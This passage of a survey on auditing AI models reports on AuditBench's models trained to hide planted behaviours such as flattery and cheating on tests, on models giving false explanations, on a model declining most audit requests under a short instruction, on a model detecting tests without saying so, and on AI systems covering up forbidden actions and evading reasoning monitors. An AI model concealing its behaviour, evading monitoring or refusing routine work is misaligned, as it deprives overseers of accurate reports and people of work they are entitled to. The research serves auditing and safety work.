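The researchers drew 60 random sets of test images at each of several sizes and checked whether sets with higher diversity or coverage scores revealed more faults. They counted a group of similar errors as one fault, because a hundred misread images may all have the same cause. For four of the networks, the rank correlation between geometric diversity and faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 at every size. Most of the correlations for the coverage criteria were too weak to distinguish from chance, and some were unstable. On one network, the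 correlation for a criterion based on extreme neuron outputs was −0.30 for sets of 100 images and +0.32 for sets of 200.

Diversity and faults both depended on image features, which could by itself produce a correlation. The researchers checked for this on two networks by counting how many groups of images of any kind each set covered, and found no significant positive relation between that count and faults. The correlation of 0.3 is still modest, so although diversity is a better guide than coverage for choosing ordinary test images, a diverse test set can easily miss a particular fault. The result also doesn't apply to backdoors, because ordinary images don't contain the trigger.

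### An AI auditor and 56 models with secrets

A fair comparison of auditing methods needs models whose flaws the researchers know but the auditor doesn't. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, all made from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

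To plant the behaviours, the researchers trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave them examples of answers that didn't reveal it, while a method called KTO also penalised answers that did.

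The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, so each overall figure below comes from 896 runs.

Three of the black-box tools change how the model receives text. Prefilling sets the first words of its reply. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion removes the chat format and lets it continue raw text. In the "scaffolded" versions, another language model, instead of the auditor, writes a varied set of prompts for the tool.

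| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| White-box: pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Two of the five white-box tools added a vector to the activations to make the model more honest or more likely to confess. The other three were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models trained on documents and then with SFT, the tools raised the auditor's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and then with SFT, success was about 34% with or without them. After KTO, the tools lowered the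 auditor's success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on both kinds of model.

The success of the black-box tools also depended on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, probably because those models had been trained to continue raw text. Its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. On conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future system with a real hidden flaw, so the 58% figure is a poor predictor of how a real audit would go.

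White-box tools helped in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With sparse autoencoders, it found features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the auditor find this. But scaffolded user sampling made the model write messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

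Each white-box tool in AuditBench read or changed a single layer, either 40 or 50 of the model's 80, so the benchmark doesn't test layer-by-layer analysis as a whole. The autoencoders, logit lens and oracles also worked from activations on 50 general prompts that the researchers had fixed beforehand. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of a particular law might leave little trace in those activations.

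A low score can also mean that the auditor used a good tool badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it. On a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was very close to the answer, but the auditor went on asking general coding questions. The honesty vector, by contrast, made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on those. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is no longer a strong model, and a better one might get more out of every tool.

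### When explanations are missing or false

If a white-box tool helps an auditor find something, better questions might have found it too. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the tool's contribution from what better questions could find. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input describes something like a car or a film in ten named fields, and each rule depends on one to four of those fields. For example, a model deciding whether to break a safety policy might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70.

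A third of the models learned to explain their answers truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and the rest learned no explanations. The auditor, GPT-5.1, received ten random inputs with the audited model's answers, plus the output of one tool on the same inputs, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often its predictions matched the audited model's answers. Each average is uncertain by about two points either way.

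| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

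Gradients measure how strongly each field affects the gap between the scores for yes and no, and relevance patching is a more refined version of this. Both added roughly 3 to 5 points when explanations were missing or false. The logit lens, the autoencoder and circuit tracing, which tries to follow the chain of features that produces an answer, gave no reliable benefit. When the explanation was true, just reading it worked best.

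The researchers also ran a program that searched for decision trees that fit the ten answers and combined their votes on each new input. It used neither a language model nor the network's internals, and scored 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% with a false one. Knowing the rule's form therefore helped nearly as much as the best white-box tool, though real auditors rarely know that much about a flaw.

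Relevance patching was much better at identifying the right fields than the accuracy figures suggest. It raised the F1 score for naming the correct fields from 61.6% with no explanation to 78.4%. The auditor still had to work out the thresholds, and ten examples are often too few for that. With only three examples, relevance patching's lead in accuracy grew to about 10 percentage points.

To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave the fields. Whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 2% in the logit lens's. Which field was being scored explained nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores, regardless of the rule. The prompt already names every field, so an auditor learns nothing new from a tool that detects "risk" and "logging" in the activations.

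### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a bound on how much any white-box tool can improve predictions. Let X be a new input and Y the model's answer to it. D is the set of questions and answers that the auditor has seen, V is the model's explanation, and W is the output of the tool. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

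0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The conditional mutual information I measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. Its unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the tool provides 0.02 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation states the complete rule, the answer follows from V and X, so I is zero and no tool can help.

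Extra information can hurt a real auditor, as the honesty vector in AuditBench shows. The left side of the formula represents the argument that it can't, which is true for a perfect predictor because it can ignore a useless tool. A real auditor can also benefit from a tool that contains no new information, if it helps the auditor notice something they had overlooked.

Pando's models are small and its rules are simple. Zhong and colleagues take this as a bad sign for the tools that failed, because real audits are harder. To see whether better use of the tools would help, they had Claude Code try 78 variations over about 25 hours. The best gained only one or two points over relevance patching. But the auditor in these tests couldn't choose its own inputs, and being able to choose them is one of the main strengths of black-box testing.

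### Letting the auditor choose its queries

Two studies from November 2026 gave the auditor that freedom. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted relationships in the data, such as a risk that starts to rise when a laboratory value passes 6, and asked GPT-6 Astra to work out what each network computed.

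When GPT-6 Astra had the weights in its prompt but no tools, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. It became unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights, where it found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. In the other conditions it could run calculations, and the networks had up to 38,401 weights. It recovered the relationship in all 27 runs where it had the weights and in all 12 where it could only request the network's predictions. Its descriptions of the largest networks were equally accurate with or without access to the weights.

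With a one-sentence instruction and no tools, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, usually on the grounds that the question could not be answered exactly. It declined none when a longer instruction told it to make reasonable choices and continue.

The second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used real data from a large stroke trial. The researchers trained eight models, two of them neural networks, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times through queries alone and was not told which ones had planted flaws.

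GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and the three misses were all on the model with the smallest reversal. A script that the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24, but they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave the script a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds, so neither result shows how well an auditor would do with a flaw that nobody had thought of.

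False alarms were the larger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described real behavior that was too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. But it listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, and a program can check each report by querying the model again.

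Access to the weights made little difference here either, although the researchers tested this only on the two clean networks. GPT-6 Astra's description explained 95.1% of the variation in those networks' predictions when Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't.

These models are nearly ideal for black-box testing because they have at most 25 inputs, all with clear meanings, and the planted subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients. An auditor who tries a few thousand sensible combinations of inputs will find a flaw that affects so many patients. The same approach would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered only by a particular five-word phrase.

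### Behaviour that nobody planted

All the flaws discussed so far were deliberate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence that reading activations can help with unintended ones. Its tool uses two language models, one that turns an activation vector into a written description and another that reconstructs the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description should contain much of what the vector represents, though nothing forces the description to be true.

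Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although its written answer didn't mention this. A black-box auditor who reads only the answer can't see that directly. AI auditors with the tool also did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

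Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the same tool, along with activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, on behaviour that arose naturally. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code:

```
return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
```

With max = 10 and min = 2, this code returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Its range was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two variables a and b, it was wrong in 1 of 30, so the original names caused most of the errors.

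An automated system found thousands of such cases by sampling real user conversations, flagging odd answers and testing changes to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Opus 4.8 could also call one of three tools up to five times to read the activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

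The researchers' explanation is that the tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them, which fits the first section's account of probes. The autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. A planted behaviour is easier to notice because fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt. When a natural mistake comes from the names of two variables, those names are already in the prompt.

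Karvonen and colleagues also reviewed four published cases in which researchers had used the natural-language autoencoder to suggest why a model misbehaved. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the tool revealed what black-box analysis could not, although it can still be useful as a second source of evidence that makes a guess more credible.

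This test allowed the tools only to read activations. It excluded activation patching and steering because they come close to running the experiment that the auditor was supposed to predict. In all of the cases, a tester can also change the prompt and see what happens. White-box tools might be more valuable for questions that changing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test, but the tools' answers to those questions are also hard to check.

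### Why black-box monitoring may get weaker

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of bad intentions. This is black-box monitoring because it uses only what the model writes. Anthropic expects it to become less reliable because more capable models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

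Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey mentions recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to those actions, but the written record may not show it.

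Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved much of its effort from seeking a complete account of how networks work to building tools that could be useful within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. These are good reasons to develop white-box monitors, but the tests on AuditBench and natural behaviour suggest that many of the tools still need improvement.

### Matching the access to the flaw

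The controlled comparisons mostly cover hidden behaviours and wrong rules, which a tester can observe by asking the right question. Finding other flaws depends much more on internal access. Detectors in the TrojAI programme could flag a backdoored model without knowing the trigger, and verification can sometimes prove that no small change to an input will alter its label, which no number of black-box tests can do. For membership inference, researchers still disagree about whether access to the weights provides more information than the loss.

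An auditor with both kinds of access can use results from one to guide the other. In the AuditBench case, for example, features about regulation led to questions about regulation. The table lists what each approach needs and where it tends to fail.

| Flaw | Access needed | Cost | Inspection can miss | Black-box tests can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious code in a model file | the file | low, a short script | attacks through the library's own modules | code that runs before the first test |
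| Adversarial examples | gradients for an attack, weights for a proof | low for an attack, high for proofs about many inputs | inputs outside the proved region | rare harmful directions that random noise doesn't reach |
| Backdoor with a secret trigger | weights, often with clean models for comparison | milliseconds for a small classifier, far more for trigger searches | backdoors in large models or by attackers who know the detector | almost any trigger that nobody tries |
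| Hidden habit of a chatbot | chat, ideally with raw text completion | many automated conversations | habits with no clear trace at the chosen layer | habits limited to unusual situations |
| Weakened refusals | outputs, plus activations for a monitor | low | changes that make an old alarm threshold wrong | harmful requests in untested wording |
| Leaked training data | output probabilities, sometimes gradients | high if the test needs many reference models | members, if the auditor lacks the other training records | traces that don't affect the loss |
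| Wrong rule in a small prediction model | predictions | a median of 16 minutes per audit in the stroke study | rules in larger networks, if the auditor can't run calculations | weak effects and rare combinations of inputs |
| Failed training | code and measurements from the run | seconds to minutes for small programs | causes outside the layer with odd numbers | the location of the fault |
| Slow layer | a profiler on the machine | a few extra runs | queues and delays between machines | which layer is slow |
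| Damage from pruning or quantization | outputs of the changed model | a full test after each change | interactions between changed layers | skills that the test doesn't cover |
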